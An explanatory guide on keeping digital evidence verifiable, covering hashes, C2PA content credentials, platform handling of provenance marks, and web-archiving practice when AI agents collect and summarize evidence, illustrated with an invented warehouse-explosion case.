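# Keeping evidence verifiable when AI systems collect, transcribe and summarize it

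## What makes evidence verifiable, and what AI changes

Evidence is verifiable when a person who does not trust its holder can check it. Courts have long had ways to check physical evidence such as a knife or a paper contract, but much of the evidence that courts, war-crimes investigators and newsrooms now handle is digital, such as phone videos, social-media posts, web pages, satellite images and recorded interviews. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that anyone can copy, move or alter a digital file without leaving a perceptible trace unless some mechanism prevents or detects the change.

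Verifying evidence depends mostly on two kinds of record. *Provenance* is the record of where an item came from and what people and software have done to it since. *Chain of custody* is a narrower record of who held the item, when, and what they did with it. The Engine Room's *Resources for Human Rights Documenters* describes a custody record as tracking the item's location from collection to trial, everyone who handled it, and why they did. The *Berkeley Protocol*, the UN human rights office's manual for investigations that use public online material, states that lawyers must typically establish authenticity and chain of custody before a court will admit such material. The Engine Room notes that a court may still admit an item with an imperfect chain, but that judges give more weight to an item with a strong one.

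Generative AI makes evidence harder to verify because almost anyone can use it to make a convincing forgery, and because investigators now use it to collect, transcribe and summarize real evidence.

### Four questions about one video

In this invented case, an explosion destroys a warehouse, and an account that none of the investigators recognize posts a short video of it. The team uses an AI agent, a program that browses and acts with little supervision, to save 10,000 captures of related web pages. The investigators also record 40 hours of interviews. They must turn all of this material into a report of 400 factual statements. One person would need about four working weeks to look at each capture for a minute, and 40 hours of ordinary speech contains about 360,000 words, so the team also uses AI for the transcripts and the summary.

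*Integrity* means that the video file has not changed since a stated moment, in this case when the team downloaded it. *Authenticity* means that the video is what the party offering it (the *proponent*) says it is, in this case footage of this explosion, at this warehouse, on this date. *Reliability* depends on the purpose. A phone video may be good evidence that a blast happened but poor evidence of how big it was. *Weight* is how much the video counts in the decision once the court has admitted it. If everyone accepts that the warehouse blew up and the argument is over who did it, an authentic and reliable video of the fireball may count for very little.

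A file can fail one of these tests and pass another. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (Dashti, 2026), an article about the International Criminal Court, describes how footage of atrocities passes through reposts, compression and messaging apps before an investigator sees it. Such a copy no longer matches the original bit for bit, but it may still show exactly what the party presenting it claims.

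The opposite failure, preserving a fake carefully, is easier to miss. Suppose somebody made the warehouse video with an AI generator on Monday night and posted it on Tuesday morning. The team downloads it within the hour, computes a hash, gets a timestamp from an outside service, stores the file on a drive that prevents overwriting, and logs everyone who opens it. Two years later the hash still matches and the log has no gaps. The records are all accurate, but the video is still fake. The same thing could happen without AI if the person had filmed a real fireball in a quarry and posted it as footage of the warehouse. The team would then have preserved a staged recording just as carefully.

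Dashti makes the same argument about hashes and custody records. They can show that nobody changed a file after collection, but a wholly synthetic file can also have a coherent history of upload and preservation. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federally appointed judges, takes the same position in its 20 October 2026 guidance on digital media evidence. According to *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), a lawyer's summary of that guidance, the Council tells judges to treat authentication, reliability and weight as separate questions, and to distinguish a challenge to the file from a challenge to what the file shows. It also warns them against treating a system's routine operation as proof of authenticity, because somebody can alter footage after a working camera has recorded it.

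### Hashes, signatures, timestamps and metadata

A *hash* is a short value that a program computes from a file and that changes if any bit of the file changes. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any input, from a word to a two-hour film, into 64 characters. The two words below differ only in the case of one letter, which is a single bit in standard text encoding.

| Input | SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
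| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e26e83b2ac5b9e29e1b161e5c1fa7425e73043362938b9824 |
| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25f561a6fc938b2e264306ec304eda518007d1764826381969 |

The investigating team records the video's hash when they download it. An expert for the other side can later run the same function on the copy in court, and if the values match, the two files are identical bit for bit. If they don't match, someone may have tampered with the file, or a platform may have just compressed it. Re-encoding, recompressing or converting an image changes its hash even when the picture looks identical (*Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, 2026). "Soft" hashes, which stay the same through minor edits, can help find such copies, but two different images can share the same soft hash. For that reason, *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and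 colleagues, 2026), recommends that a person review the matches.

A *digital signature* links a file to a key, which a hash alone does not do. The signer's software hashes the file and combines the result with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this file and that the file has not changed since. *Witnessd* (2026), a paper about proving how a text came to exist, gives the example of Alice, who signs a document. Her signature proves that she has the key and attests to the content, but not that she wrote it. She could have had a language model write the text, made up a series of earlier drafts, and signed the hash of each one.

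The same limit applies to media signed under C2PA, the open standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. Microsoft co-founded the coalition, but Young and colleagues still write that valid provenance data does not prove the content true, and that viewers can trust the content only as far as they trust the signer. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) adds that a signed history cannot reveal an event that nobody entered in it.

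A dishonest custodian who holds both a file and the only record of its hash can change the file and record a new hash. *Hash chaining* makes this harder. Each item's hash is calculated from both the item and the previous item's hash, so a change to capture number 40 changes every hash from 40 onward. But a custodian who controls the whole chain can recompute it from that point, so someone other than the custodian has to hold part of the record.

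A *trusted timestamp* is an outside service's signed record of when it received a file's hash. The team sends the service the video's hash, but not the video. The service adds the time from its own clock, signs the hash and time together, and returns them. The team then cannot replace the file and claim that the replacement dates from the day of the download, unless the service colludes or loses control of its key. The timestamp shows only that the file existed by that time. If the warehouse exploded at 14:00 and the timestamp reads 14:05, a forger with no advance knowledge of the explosion had five minutes to fake the video. If the timestamp were from three days later, the forger would have had ample time.

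*Metadata* is information about a file that usually accompanies it, such as the time of capture, the device and sometimes the coordinates. Ordinary metadata has no signature, and Young and colleagues warn that people can easily edit it. Even an unedited timestamp is only as accurate as the clock that produced it. In *R. v. Hernandez-Viera* (2025), an Ontario appeal after a shooting, the appellant argued that the trial judge should not have accepted a security camera's own timestamps. *Comment apprécier l'horodatage d'une preuve vidéo* (2026) reports that the judge had relied on a line of cases going back to 1950 about trusting measuring devices in common use. The camera's timestamps were not trusted timestamps, because no third party had vouched for its clock. Missing metadata is ambiguous too, since messaging applications may strip it from genuine files.

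### Cheap forgeries and the liar's dividend

Courts have long dealt with forged documents and doctored photographs. *Evaluating acknowledged AI-generated evidence*, a guide for judges from the US National Center for State Courts (NCSC), reports that AI has made convincing fakes easier to produce than ever, and that more sophisticated AI has made them harder to detect. Young and colleagues expect most media to become a mixture of real and synthetic material. They also expect "compositional" deepfakes, in which a forger combines real and engineered events into a persuasive false history over time. This would make it harder to verify a video by comparing it with other material, because the same forger may have produced that material too.

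*Synthetic media* (images, audio, video or text made or altered with generative AI) also weaken genuine evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a video shows a warehouse exploding, and that there is a 50% chance such a video would surface if the explosion happened. When a convincing fake required a film studio, the chance of such a video surfacing without an explosion might have been 1 in 1,000. The video would then be 500 times as likely if the explosion happened as if it did not, and a person who started at even odds should end up more than 99% confident that it happened. If the chance of a fake rises to 1 in 10, the ratio falls to 5, and the same person should be only about 83% confident, even though the video itself has not changed.

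A checkable history can restore much of that. If half of genuine videos come with one, and only 1 forger in 50 can produce one, then a video with a checkable history is 125 times as likely to appear if the explosion happened as if it didn't. The numbers are arbitrary, but they show that provenance is worth the trouble only if honest people can supply it and forgers mostly can't.

So a juror who trusts a video on its own less than before may be reasoning well. The *liar's dividend* is the advantage a dishonest person gains from that doubt by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, because everybody knows that fakes exist. Dashti takes the term from the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron, who described the effect in 2019, and gives the example of a commander who responds to a recording of an unlawful order by saying that someone cloned the voice. The commander can gain from this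 claim without convincing the judges. It takes one sentence to make, but answering it may require the original file, platform records, the device, laboratory analysis and an expert, which delays the trial.

Commentators disagree about how alarmed courts should be. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn has warned against panic because courts already have authentication rules, expert witnesses, cross-examination and sanctions. Dashti accepts that these tools remain useful but answers that a party can now claim almost any image or recording is fake, whereas older complaints concerned a particular forged letter. A poor defendant who has good reason to doubt a video may also be unable to pay for the analysis that would prove it fake. Mach (2026), in *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada’s rules*, reports that Canadian litigators expect both more deepfakes and more accusations that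 real evidence is fake.

### AI between the source and the reader

In the invented case, forgery concerns one item, or perhaps a few hundred if some of the captured pages are fakes. AI's second role affects nearly all the other evidence. The Law Commission of Ontario's *Toronto Roundtable Report* describes known and proposed uses of AI that affect how evidence is generated, collected and analysed in criminal cases. *AI Justice Atlas Canada* reports that by June 2026 Canadian courts themselves were using AI mainly for translation, transcription pilots and legal research.

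A conventional custody record fits this work badly because it tracks an object. It can account for a recording from the interview room to the courtroom, but a transcript of that recording is a new statement about it. A transcript, translation or summary that a person or program makes from source evidence is called a *derived record*. Suppose a witness says "I didn't see the truck leave" and the transcript reads "I did see the truck leave". Both files still match their hashes and both custody logs are complete, because the error was made during transcription, a step that neither log covers.

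Checking the transcript therefore also requires a *source span* and a *processing log*. The source span is the exact passage, time range or image region that supports a statement, such as the five seconds of the interview in which the witness mentions the truck. The processing log records which AI system turned which input into which output, with what settings and human edits. A reader can catch this one mistake with the span, but needs the log to find out whether the same system, on the same settings, also produced the other 39 hours of transcript. These checks matter because the report's author may never open the audio. If the summarizing model works from the transcript, the false sighting of the truck can become one of the 400 statements, with a citation that correctly points to the transcript containing the error.

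A similar problem in collection is harder to fix. Each of the 10,000 captures may be a faithful copy of a page, but the pages the agent skipped leave no files to hash. Without a record of the agent's searches and choices, an opponent can't argue that it missed exculpatory pages.

Lawyers have begun to sort evidence by AI's role in it. Canadian Lawyer's *An AI safety solution network is designing a framework* credits the researcher Maura Grossman and the former US judge Paul Grimm with the basic division between acknowledged and unacknowledged AI-generated evidence. The Canadian Judicial Council's 2026 guidance, as Lee summarizes it, includes a third category for documents that people prepare with AI's help.

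| Kind | What it covers | Main concern | Example from the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | A party discloses the use of AI, as with an enhanced image or an expert's AI-assisted software | Reliability | A frame of the video that the team sharpened with AI and labelled as such |
| Unacknowledged | A party presents AI-generated or AI-altered material as an authentic record | Authenticity | The video itself, if somebody generated it |
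| Indirect | AI helped to prepare a document such as an affidavit, expert report or chronology, but its output is not itself the exhibit | Accountability | An investigator's witness statement, drafted with AI from the team's report |

At the start of a dispute, nobody may know whether an item belongs in the second row. NCSC therefore uses the term *alleged* unacknowledged evidence, which also covers a genuine video that an opponent has wrongly called fake. The line between the first two rows can also blur. Dashti notes that ordinary smartphones use AI to improve pictures as they take them, without making a deceptive deepfake. The owner may not know that there is anything to disclose.

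Indirect evidence raises a concern that no test on a file can settle. The document remains the evidence of the person who adopts it. According to Lee, the Council wants judges to find out whether that person read the whole draft, what facts they can cite for each claim, and which parts come from their own knowledge rather than the software. An investigator who adopts all 400 statements as their own testimony is responsible for every one, including those based on interviews they have never listened to.

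## Signing photographs, video and audio when they are recorded

The warehouse video in the invented case had no record of its history before somebody posted it, so the team's hash and timestamp could only cover what happened afterwards. The C2PA standard lets a phone or camera start that record at the moment of capture. Suppose a bystander filmed the explosion on a phone that supports it.

### What the phone signs

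The phone's software first gathers *assertions*, which are statements about the recording. *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) lists two that every manifest must contain. One lists the actions taken on the file, such as "created" or "edited". The other is a *hard binding*, a hash that ties the manifest to the content. The phone may add its model, the time, the coordinates and a thumbnail. The software then lists the assertions in a *claim* and signs the claim with a secret key. The assertions, claim and signature form the manifest, which the software usually embeds in the file. Photographs and audio recordings go through the same steps.

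Anyone can make a key, so the signer also needs a certificate, a document in which a certificate authority vouches for the key's holder. C2PA uses X.509 certificates, the type that browsers use to check websites. It publishes a *trust list* of the authorities it accepts and a similar list of timestamp services.

If the phone is online, it can also get a trusted timestamp. If it is offline, it can still sign, and somebody can add a timestamp later as long as the certificate has not expired. A person who films during a network blackout and reconnects six hours later has outside proof only that the clip existed six hours after the event. The capture time in the manifest comes from the phone's own clock.

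A *validator* is software that checks manifests. It recomputes the hash, checks the signature and traces the certificate back to the trust list. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, has separate terms for the possible results. A *well-formed* manifest has a readable structure, and a *valid* one also passes the cryptographic checks. A *trusted* manifest comes from a signer whose certificate leads to the trust list. A forger with a home-made certificate can produce a manifest that is valid but not trusted. Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.80.2*, which documents a software library for reading manifests, says the library may also return "invalid" when someone has switched validation off, so that result doesn't always mean tampering.

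### One clip from capture to upload

The bystander films for 40 seconds, crops out a neighbour's front door, and posts the video. A validator's report depends on which software has handled the file.

| Step | What happens to the file | What a validator reports |
|---|---|---|
| The phone records the clip | The phone attaches a signed manifest with the action "created" | The hash matches, the signature is valid and the signer is trusted |
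| The bystander crops it in an editor that supports C2PA | The editor adds a second manifest, which lists the crop and names the original as its parent | The cropped clip matches the second manifest, and the phone's manifest appears in its history |
| The bystander crops it in an editor that ignores C2PA | The picture changes, but the phone's manifest may stay in the file | The hash no longer matches, so the clip fails |
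| A platform re-encodes the clip and drops its metadata | A new file replaces the old one | The file has no credential |

C2PA's implementation guidance describes the same kind of crop at a newspaper's picture desk. Compatible editing software checks the phone's manifest before adding its own, and records the result. Later readers depend on that record because nobody can recompute the phone's hash from the cropped file, which is missing part of the original picture. The team needs the original file to check the phone's signature against the footage itself, so the bystander should keep it.

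An honest crop in the incompatible editor produces the same hash mismatch as a malicious alteration. After the platform has replaced the file, people who download the clip cannot tell it from one that was never signed.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

C2PA has two optional ways to find a manifest that a file has lost, and both depend on a copy in an online repository. An *invisible watermark* is a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels or sound that encodes an identifier, which a decoder reads to find the stored manifest. A *fingerprint* is a soft hash that software computes from the clip and uses to look for a similar value in a database.

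| Method | Where the information is | How it fails | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | In the file, alongside the content | A screenshot or an upload removes it | The content that the hash covers has not changed since signing |
| Invisible watermark | In the pixels or sound | A skilled attacker can remove it, or copy it onto another file | The clip probably comes from the file with that identifier |
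| Fingerprint | In a database | Large edits change it, and different files can share one | The clip resembles a stored one, and a person must compare them |

Unlike a fingerprint, a watermark slightly alters the recording. Under C2PA, the software records that alteration in the manifest, so an expert can explain it later.

The implementation guidance gives an example of what these methods add. Alice films a riot and signs the video. Years later, Mallory replaces Alice's manifest with a new one that could pass every check on its own, and presents the video as footage of a recent event. Bob, a news producer, searches a repository using the video's soft hash or watermark and finds Alice's manifest, which has an earlier timestamp.

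In the Microsoft study, Young and colleagues examined how well the three methods can support one another. They assumed favourable conditions, in which a secure cloud service creates and signs the file, watermarks it, stores its fingerprint and links all the records. They then listed 60 combinations of results that a validator might get after various attacks, edits and errors. Only 20 gave high confidence that the file was the one the service had signed. In 16 of these, the manifest in the file matched the content. In the other four, the manifest was missing or didn't match, but the watermark led to a stored manifest that matched. The researchers use these four to argue for combining a signed manifest with a watermark.

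All 20 required an exact hash match, because a watermark alone cannot show that a file is unaltered. The combination would still give high confidence in the bystander's clip if somebody removed or replaced its manifest, but not once a platform had re-encoded the video. The watermark might still lead investigators to the manifest, and from there to someone who has the original. Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results while letting forensic investigators see the weaker ones. They consider fingerprints too unreliable for high confidence but useful for manual forensic work.

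### Making real footage look fake

An attacker can attach a false history to a file, remove its real one, or overload a validation service just before releasing a fake. Young and colleagues also describe *reversal* attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real.

Someone can make real media look synthetic without breaking any cryptography. Suppose the warehouse's owner wants to discredit the bystander's clip, so he or she opens it in an AI editor, uses the software to redraw a small patch of sky, and posts the new version. The software signs an accurate manifest recording that AI modified part of the clip. If a platform reduces this to a label such as "AI-generated", viewers may dismiss the original too. Young and colleagues would have validators show the edited region and a thumbnail of the original so that viewers can judge whether the edit matters, but this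 only helps viewers who look past the label.

In the opposite attack, the forger generates an image, strips its manifest and watermark, and takes a screen capture. The forger then signs the capture with a certificate stolen from a device and adds an assertion that a camera took it. A validator will catch this if somebody has reported the theft and the validator's list of trusted signers is up to date. In a cruder version that needs no certificate, the forger changes the date in a photo's ordinary metadata to make an old disaster look current. Validators can defend against this by ignoring unsigned metadata.

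Young and colleagues expect the most capable attackers, such as states, to be able to defeat signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints alike.

### Why the recording device limits the result

The 60 combinations were based on a cloud service, whose administrators have good reason to keep it secure, but a phone or camera belongs to a person who may be the forger. Young and colleagues conclude that conventional offline cameras and recorders cannot support high-confidence results. On most PCs, for instance, the owner can replace or modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Hardware can prevent the owner from copying the secret key, but it does little to stop an unauthorized program from using the key to put a genuine signature on false assertions. *From Forensics to Ecosystems (2026)*, a paper on watermarks for AI oversight, therefore claims too much when it treats C2PA's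 signatures as assurance that the signed information is accurate.

Phones are easier to secure than PCs. Android and iOS can detect whether the owner has unlocked full control of the system, and can confirm cryptographically that the expected signing software is running unmodified. Some high-end cameras may have secure chips. Young and colleagues want more devices to sign inside a *secure enclave*, an isolated area that other programs cannot reach, and they warn that the path from the sensor to the enclave also needs protection. They also say secure offline signing has to become widely available, because people in many high-risk situations can't use an online service. But even a perfectly secure phone could film a screen playing an AI-generated explosion, and the clip would carry a genuine signature and a true statement that a camera had recorded it.

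C2PA addresses weak devices by putting a security level in each signing certificate. The certificate authority assigns the level after examining the product's design and its state at the time of issue. Version 2.3 of the specification, from December 2025, lets makers obtain certificates that reflect the security of offline signing. It's unclear how much a court could infer from a security level. The Microsoft study describes the levels as enforced in one passage and as partly forthcoming in another, and notes that there is no guidance yet on how they should affect what viewers see.

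*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an independent security analysis by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), found that C2PA certifies products largely on the makers' own statements, without examining the products' workings or source code. C2PA says its programme allows third-party testing. A party that relies on a security level would be wise to bring evidence about the device as well.

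Golaszewski and colleagues also changed the GPS location in a photo from a certified phone, Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a certified validator displayed the false location without a warning. The phone had put the location in an *exclusion range*, a part of the file that the hash does not cover. The researchers could also replace timestamps, because the signed data doesn't refer to them. They advise against relying on C2PA for legal evidence yet. C2PA version 2.3 and the Pixel adopted some of their suggestions, but they write that version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their concerns. Investigators can reduce the timestamp problem by getting their own timestamp on the file when they receive it, but they can't fix a device that signs the wrong data.

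### Nikon's withdrawn certificates

Signing at capture is recent. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) dates the start of major deployments to 2025. Young and colleagues list the Google Pixel 10, the Leica M11-P, the Canon EOS R1 and R5 Mark II, and the Nikon Z6III among devices that support C2PA.

Nikon added signing to the Z6III on 27 August 2025, mainly for media organizations and creators who need a high level of trust. Within days Adam Horshack, who owned the camera, got it to sign an image from another camera. He put a memory card holding the unsigned image, which showed the words "Hacked by Horshack!", into the Z6III and used the multiple-exposure mode to overlay it on a black frame taken with the lens cap on. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the Z6III signed the result and that it passed the Content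 Authenticity Initiative's online validator. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. He didn't have to steal a key or break the signature, because the camera signed images that did not come from its own sensor.

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the suspension only stopped new users from installing certificates. Photographers who already had one could keep signing if they didn't connect the camera to Nikon's cloud. Nikon then told users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued (Nikon Rumors, *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*). As a result, even the credentials on genuine photographs from those weeks could no longer prove provenance.

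Revocation works only if validators check for it. Golaszewski and colleagues date Nikon's revocation to November 2025. When they later tested a forged Z6III image, Adobe's validator accepted the signature and another certified validator, Verifieddit, rejected it. Neither reported the revocation to the user. The specification makes the check optional, partly because asking a certificate authority about a certificate raises privacy concerns. A lawyer who receives a "valid" result should ask which validator produced it and whether that validator checked for revocation.

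### What platforms keep, and what the law requires

Many investigators get footage from social media, so platforms largely decide whether a credential reaches them. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested this on 21 September 2026. They made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms. Fifteen of the files had machine-readable marks of their AI origin. A day later, the researchers checked which posts had an automatic AI label.

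| Platform | Uploads labelled as AI |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| All four | 36 of 59 (61%) |

When they downloaded the posts again, most of the original marks were gone. The marks that remained were mainly those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could detect, such as Google's SynthID watermark. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own label into the downloaded files, and YouTube left C2PA signals in some.

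The numbers come from one account and a small set of files. All of the files were AI-made, so the test did not measure what happens to a clip signed by a phone. It does show that a platform can read a mark, act on it and still distribute the file without it. Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 public posts and found that 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were directly visible. Viewers had to open the post's description to see the rest.

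European law mainly covers synthetic content. Neither the EU AI Act nor the Digital Services Act requires a phone to sign the video it records. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers of generative AI to put machine-readable marks on its output, though systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The article also requires people who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose them, unless the use is purely personal. The Digital Services Act lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way large platforms can reduce risk, but does not require it.

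Young and colleagues described California's AI Transparency Act in January 2026, while the state was still amending it. From August 2026, the Act was to require AI providers to include hidden marks in their output. From January 2027, large platforms must detect standard provenance data, tell users when it reliably indicates that content was generated by AI or captured by a camera, and keep the data where technically feasible. From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and recorders for sale in California must give users the option to add provenance data. For investigators, the duty to keep the data may matter most, since it applies to the copies they download. But the Act covers any data that follows a widely adopted standard, so Young and colleagues warn that platforms may display ordinary metadata, which anyone can edit, alongside signed credentials.

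### What a credential can reveal about a witness

The coordinates that help place the explosion at the warehouse may also show where the bystander lives. If the phone signs everything with the same certificate, anyone can link the clip to the phone's other recordings. The World Privacy Forum notes that not all creators want to be identified. The specification calls for signing to be voluntary and lets people remove sensitive details, but the forum warns that a product could override those protections.

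C2PA's main remedy is *redaction*, in which an editor deletes an assertion, such as the location, from the earlier manifest and records the deletion in a new one. A reader can then see that something was removed without learning what it was. The bystander could give the full version to investigators in confidence and publish the redacted one.

Redaction can still leave a frightened witness exposed. If the phone's manifest includes a thumbnail, a cropped clip may still contain a small picture of the uncropped scene, including the neighbour's front door. A stranger could also use a watermark in the redacted clip to find a full manifest in a repository. C2PA's guidance recommends that repositories let creators remove entries or choose which ones the public can search, but each operator sets its own policy.

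Privacy can also conflict with security. Golaszewski and colleagues falsified a Pixel photo's location using an exclusion range that exists so people can remove a location without breaking the signature. They propose using extra signatures instead, which would still let people remove the location but would reveal whether someone had substituted a different one.

### Why a missing credential proves nothing

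Genuine and forged files can both lack a credential, so its absence does not show which kind a file is. A witness may have used an older phone, turned signing off for safety or sent the clip through an app that stripped the manifest, while a forger may have removed a manifest that disclosed the use of AI.

How suspicious a missing credential is depends on what share of genuine clips still have one when they reach investigators. Suppose 5% do, and no fakes do. Someone who starts at even odds and sees no credential should still be about 49% confident that the clip is genuine. If 95% of genuine clips arrived with a credential, that confidence should drop to about 5%. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* notes that the second situation would require credentials on practically all content, real and synthetic, and hosts that preserve them. Today's platforms are far from meeting those conditions.

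Wider adoption of signing could hurt people who cannot sign their recordings. Young and colleagues write that viewers may become more sceptical of unsigned media as they get used to credentials, and mention citizens who record human rights abuses without formal provenance tools. Courts will have to judge such recordings on other evidence.

### Barristers question a signed video

Starling Lab's *Training British Barristers in Interrogating Authenticated Digital Evidence* (2025) describes a mock hearing in London on 19 July 2025. The lab, a Stanford group that works on authenticating digital records, helped design the hearing and supplied the expert witness. It said this was the first time anyone had questioned C2PA data in a court-like setting, and in September 2025 it said such data was untested in real courts.

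The fictional case concerned an air strike in Yemen. The prosecution argued that a pilot had bombed a site and returned at about 10:30 to hit the rescuers. The pilot admitted to only one strike, on a military target at 9:00. One video had two manifests. A Sony camera created the first when it recorded the video. A collective of investigative journalists later added the second, which stated that they had verified the video. This second manifest was a signed opinion, and its reliability depended on the collective's checks.

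Six barristers with no background in digital investigations took part in a four-hour session, three on each side. By the expert's account, the questions about C2PA did not get past how someone can remove the data and how hard it is to obtain a certificate. Removal mattered little for a video that still had both manifests. The certificate question was more useful, because anyone who obtains a trusted certificate can sign false statements with it. The expert had deliberately left the defence a weakness to find: the prosecution's report contained no detailed check of the collective's certificate. The expert later suspected that this was too clever for a training exercise.

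The dispute over the pilot's second strike depended on a 90-minute gap, which a trusted timestamp might not have resolved. If a timestamp service had received the video's hash at 10:45, for example, the camera could still have recorded the video at either 9:00 or 10:30. The capture time in the manifest would have come from the camera's clock, so the defence could have asked who set the clock and whether anything outside the camera confirmed the time.

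## Collecting web material and keeping it unchanged

Unlike the video in the London mock hearing, which carried a signature from its camera, most web material has no signature from whoever made it, so its history can be checked only from the moment somebody saves it. In the warehouse case, an AI agent does most of the saving, making 10,000 captures of pages that their owners may edit or delete the next day. The team may have to defend any of those captures years later.

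### What to record at capture

Under the 2020 *Berkeley Protocol*, investigators briefly assess an item before they save it. They consider whether it is relevant and plausibly reliable, whether it is likely to disappear, whether it is safe to download, and what legal duties come with holding it. If it is likely to disappear, they save the best version they have found and keep looking for an earlier one. Graphic footage often needs to be saved this way because it can be strong evidence of a crime and platforms often remove it.

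An item that may become evidence in court needs at least the page's web address, its HTML source code and a full-page screenshot showing the date and time. The Protocol recommends adding any embedded video or image as a separate file, its metadata, useful context such as comments, details of the collection, and a hash. The collection details include the collector's name, the machine's IP address, any invented identity the collector used to log in, and the time from a synchronized clock. An automated tool should produce a technical report with all this for each item.

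The three-item minimum doesn't include a hash, but teams should still compute one at the moment of collection. Doing so takes almost no effort, and without a hash somebody could later replace the screenshot undetected.

The team then keeps two kinds of copy. Nobody alters the *evidentiary copy* after the team collects it. Analysts use *working copies*, preferably on a separate storage system. An analyst who wants to brighten the warehouse video edits a working copy, and an expert can later rehash the evidentiary copy to confirm that it hasn't changed.

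The custody log should also record every copy the team makes and what finally happens to the item. For example, the log might show that at 09:12 on 4 May a named analyst copied the video to the analysis server and that the copy's hash matched the original's. OHCHR and the Human Rights Center at UC Berkeley warn that deleting part of a data set can cause serious problems in court if nobody logged what was deleted, when and why.

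Archivists call a file "authentic" if it has not changed since collection, and the Protocol's chapter on preservation uses the word the same way. Lawyers would call that integrity, so a witness who uses "authentic" in the archivists' sense in court should explain what it means.

Storage media decay, so the team needs at least three copies on two types of storage, with one copy in another place. The Protocol also suggests regularly checking the hashes of random samples, which can reveal widespread decay but will probably miss a single altered file. If 100 of the 10,000 captures are corrupt, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If somebody has changed only one capture, the chance of including it is 3%. An ordinary computer can rehash all 10,000 captures in minutes if they average 5 megabytes each, so the team may as well check them all.

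### What each format preserves

| Format | What it preserves | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot or PDF | How the page looked to one visitor | Source code, video and most metadata |
| Page saved from a browser | The text, the images and a version of the page's code | The server's exact responses, and video or comments that load later |
| Web archive file | The server's responses, with addresses and times | Anything the capture software did not load |
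| Platform's own export | Records behind the page, such as upload times and private messages | How the page looked to the public |

Anyone can use a browser's developer tools to rewrite a comment on a page, and a screenshot of the altered page will show no trace of the edit. A screenshot is still worth having because it is the easiest record for a judge to understand and may show a layout that the source code no longer reproduces. For material that the team uses only internally, the Protocol allows a screenshot or PDF alone.

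A web archive file is better evidence of what the server sent. PageCrawl, a web-monitoring service, describes the common WACZ format as a zip file containing the server's responses in their original bytes, a list of the pages with their addresses and times, and a manifest with a SHA-256 hash for every file inside. (This manifest is unrelated to C2PA's.) According to Starling Lab's *Authenticated Web Archives*, viewing the older WARC format required complex server software, whereas a browser can open a WACZ file and load only the data it needs for each page.

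The team can use the manifest in a WACZ file to detect accidental damage, but a dishonest holder can rewrite the manifest, so the team also needs independent proof of its hash. If the agent was logged in, the archive may also contain session cookies that would let a reader into the account, so the team should end that session before disclosing the archive.

A platform's export can include information that no public page shows, such as when a user uploaded a video and from which IP address. The Protocol notes that service providers may have original versions or extra metadata, but that investigators without legal powers may be unable to demand them. An account holder can often download an export and hand it over voluntarily. Because the holder could have altered that copy, the team should ask the platform to confirm any disputed message.

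### How a working archiving tool does it

*Auto Archiver*, a tool from the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, automates much of this work. Users give it a list of web addresses, often in a spreadsheet. For each address, one set of modules fetches the content, another adds screenshots, hashes and timestamps, and a third stores the files. The tool then writes the result back to the spreadsheet. It also has modules that make WACZ files, read media metadata and compute soft hashes.

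If the main method fails, for instance because a site requires a login, the tool submits the address to the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of web pages. Bellingcat warns that this snapshot may lack videos and dynamically loaded content, so the team could end up with the warehouse post's caption but not its footage. A spreadsheet with 10,000 successful rows may therefore include incomplete captures, and someone has to check which method produced each row's capture.

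Auto Archiver's timestamp covers a text file listing the hashes that exist when the timestamping module, *timestamping_enricher*, runs. According to the module's documentation, users should run it after the hashing module, and the list leaves out inner media files such as thumbnails. If the modules run in the wrong order, a team could get a genuine timestamp that covers none of the files it cares about. An opponent should check whether the text file contains the hash of the disputed item.

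### When an AI agent chooses the pages

Auto Archiver saves content from the web addresses that people give it, whereas an AI agent also chooses the addresses, and may do so thousands of times without a person checking its choices.

The same address can show different pages depending on the visitor's account, country, language and device, and on the time of the visit. An agent on a server in Virginia might get a notice that the warehouse video is unavailable, while a resident of the town sees the video with 300 comments. Captures of both pages would be accurate. For the items that matter most, a person or a second tool should make another capture from a different account and country.

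The agent's description of a page is a derived record, and it may be wrong. If the agent reports that a comment under the video dates the explosion to Monday, it may have relied on a bad machine translation or confused two comments. To check, the team needs the server's response, which software separate from the model should save. One way is to route all of the agent's traffic through a recording program that stores and hashes each response before the model reads it, so that the agent cannot alter the saved copy.

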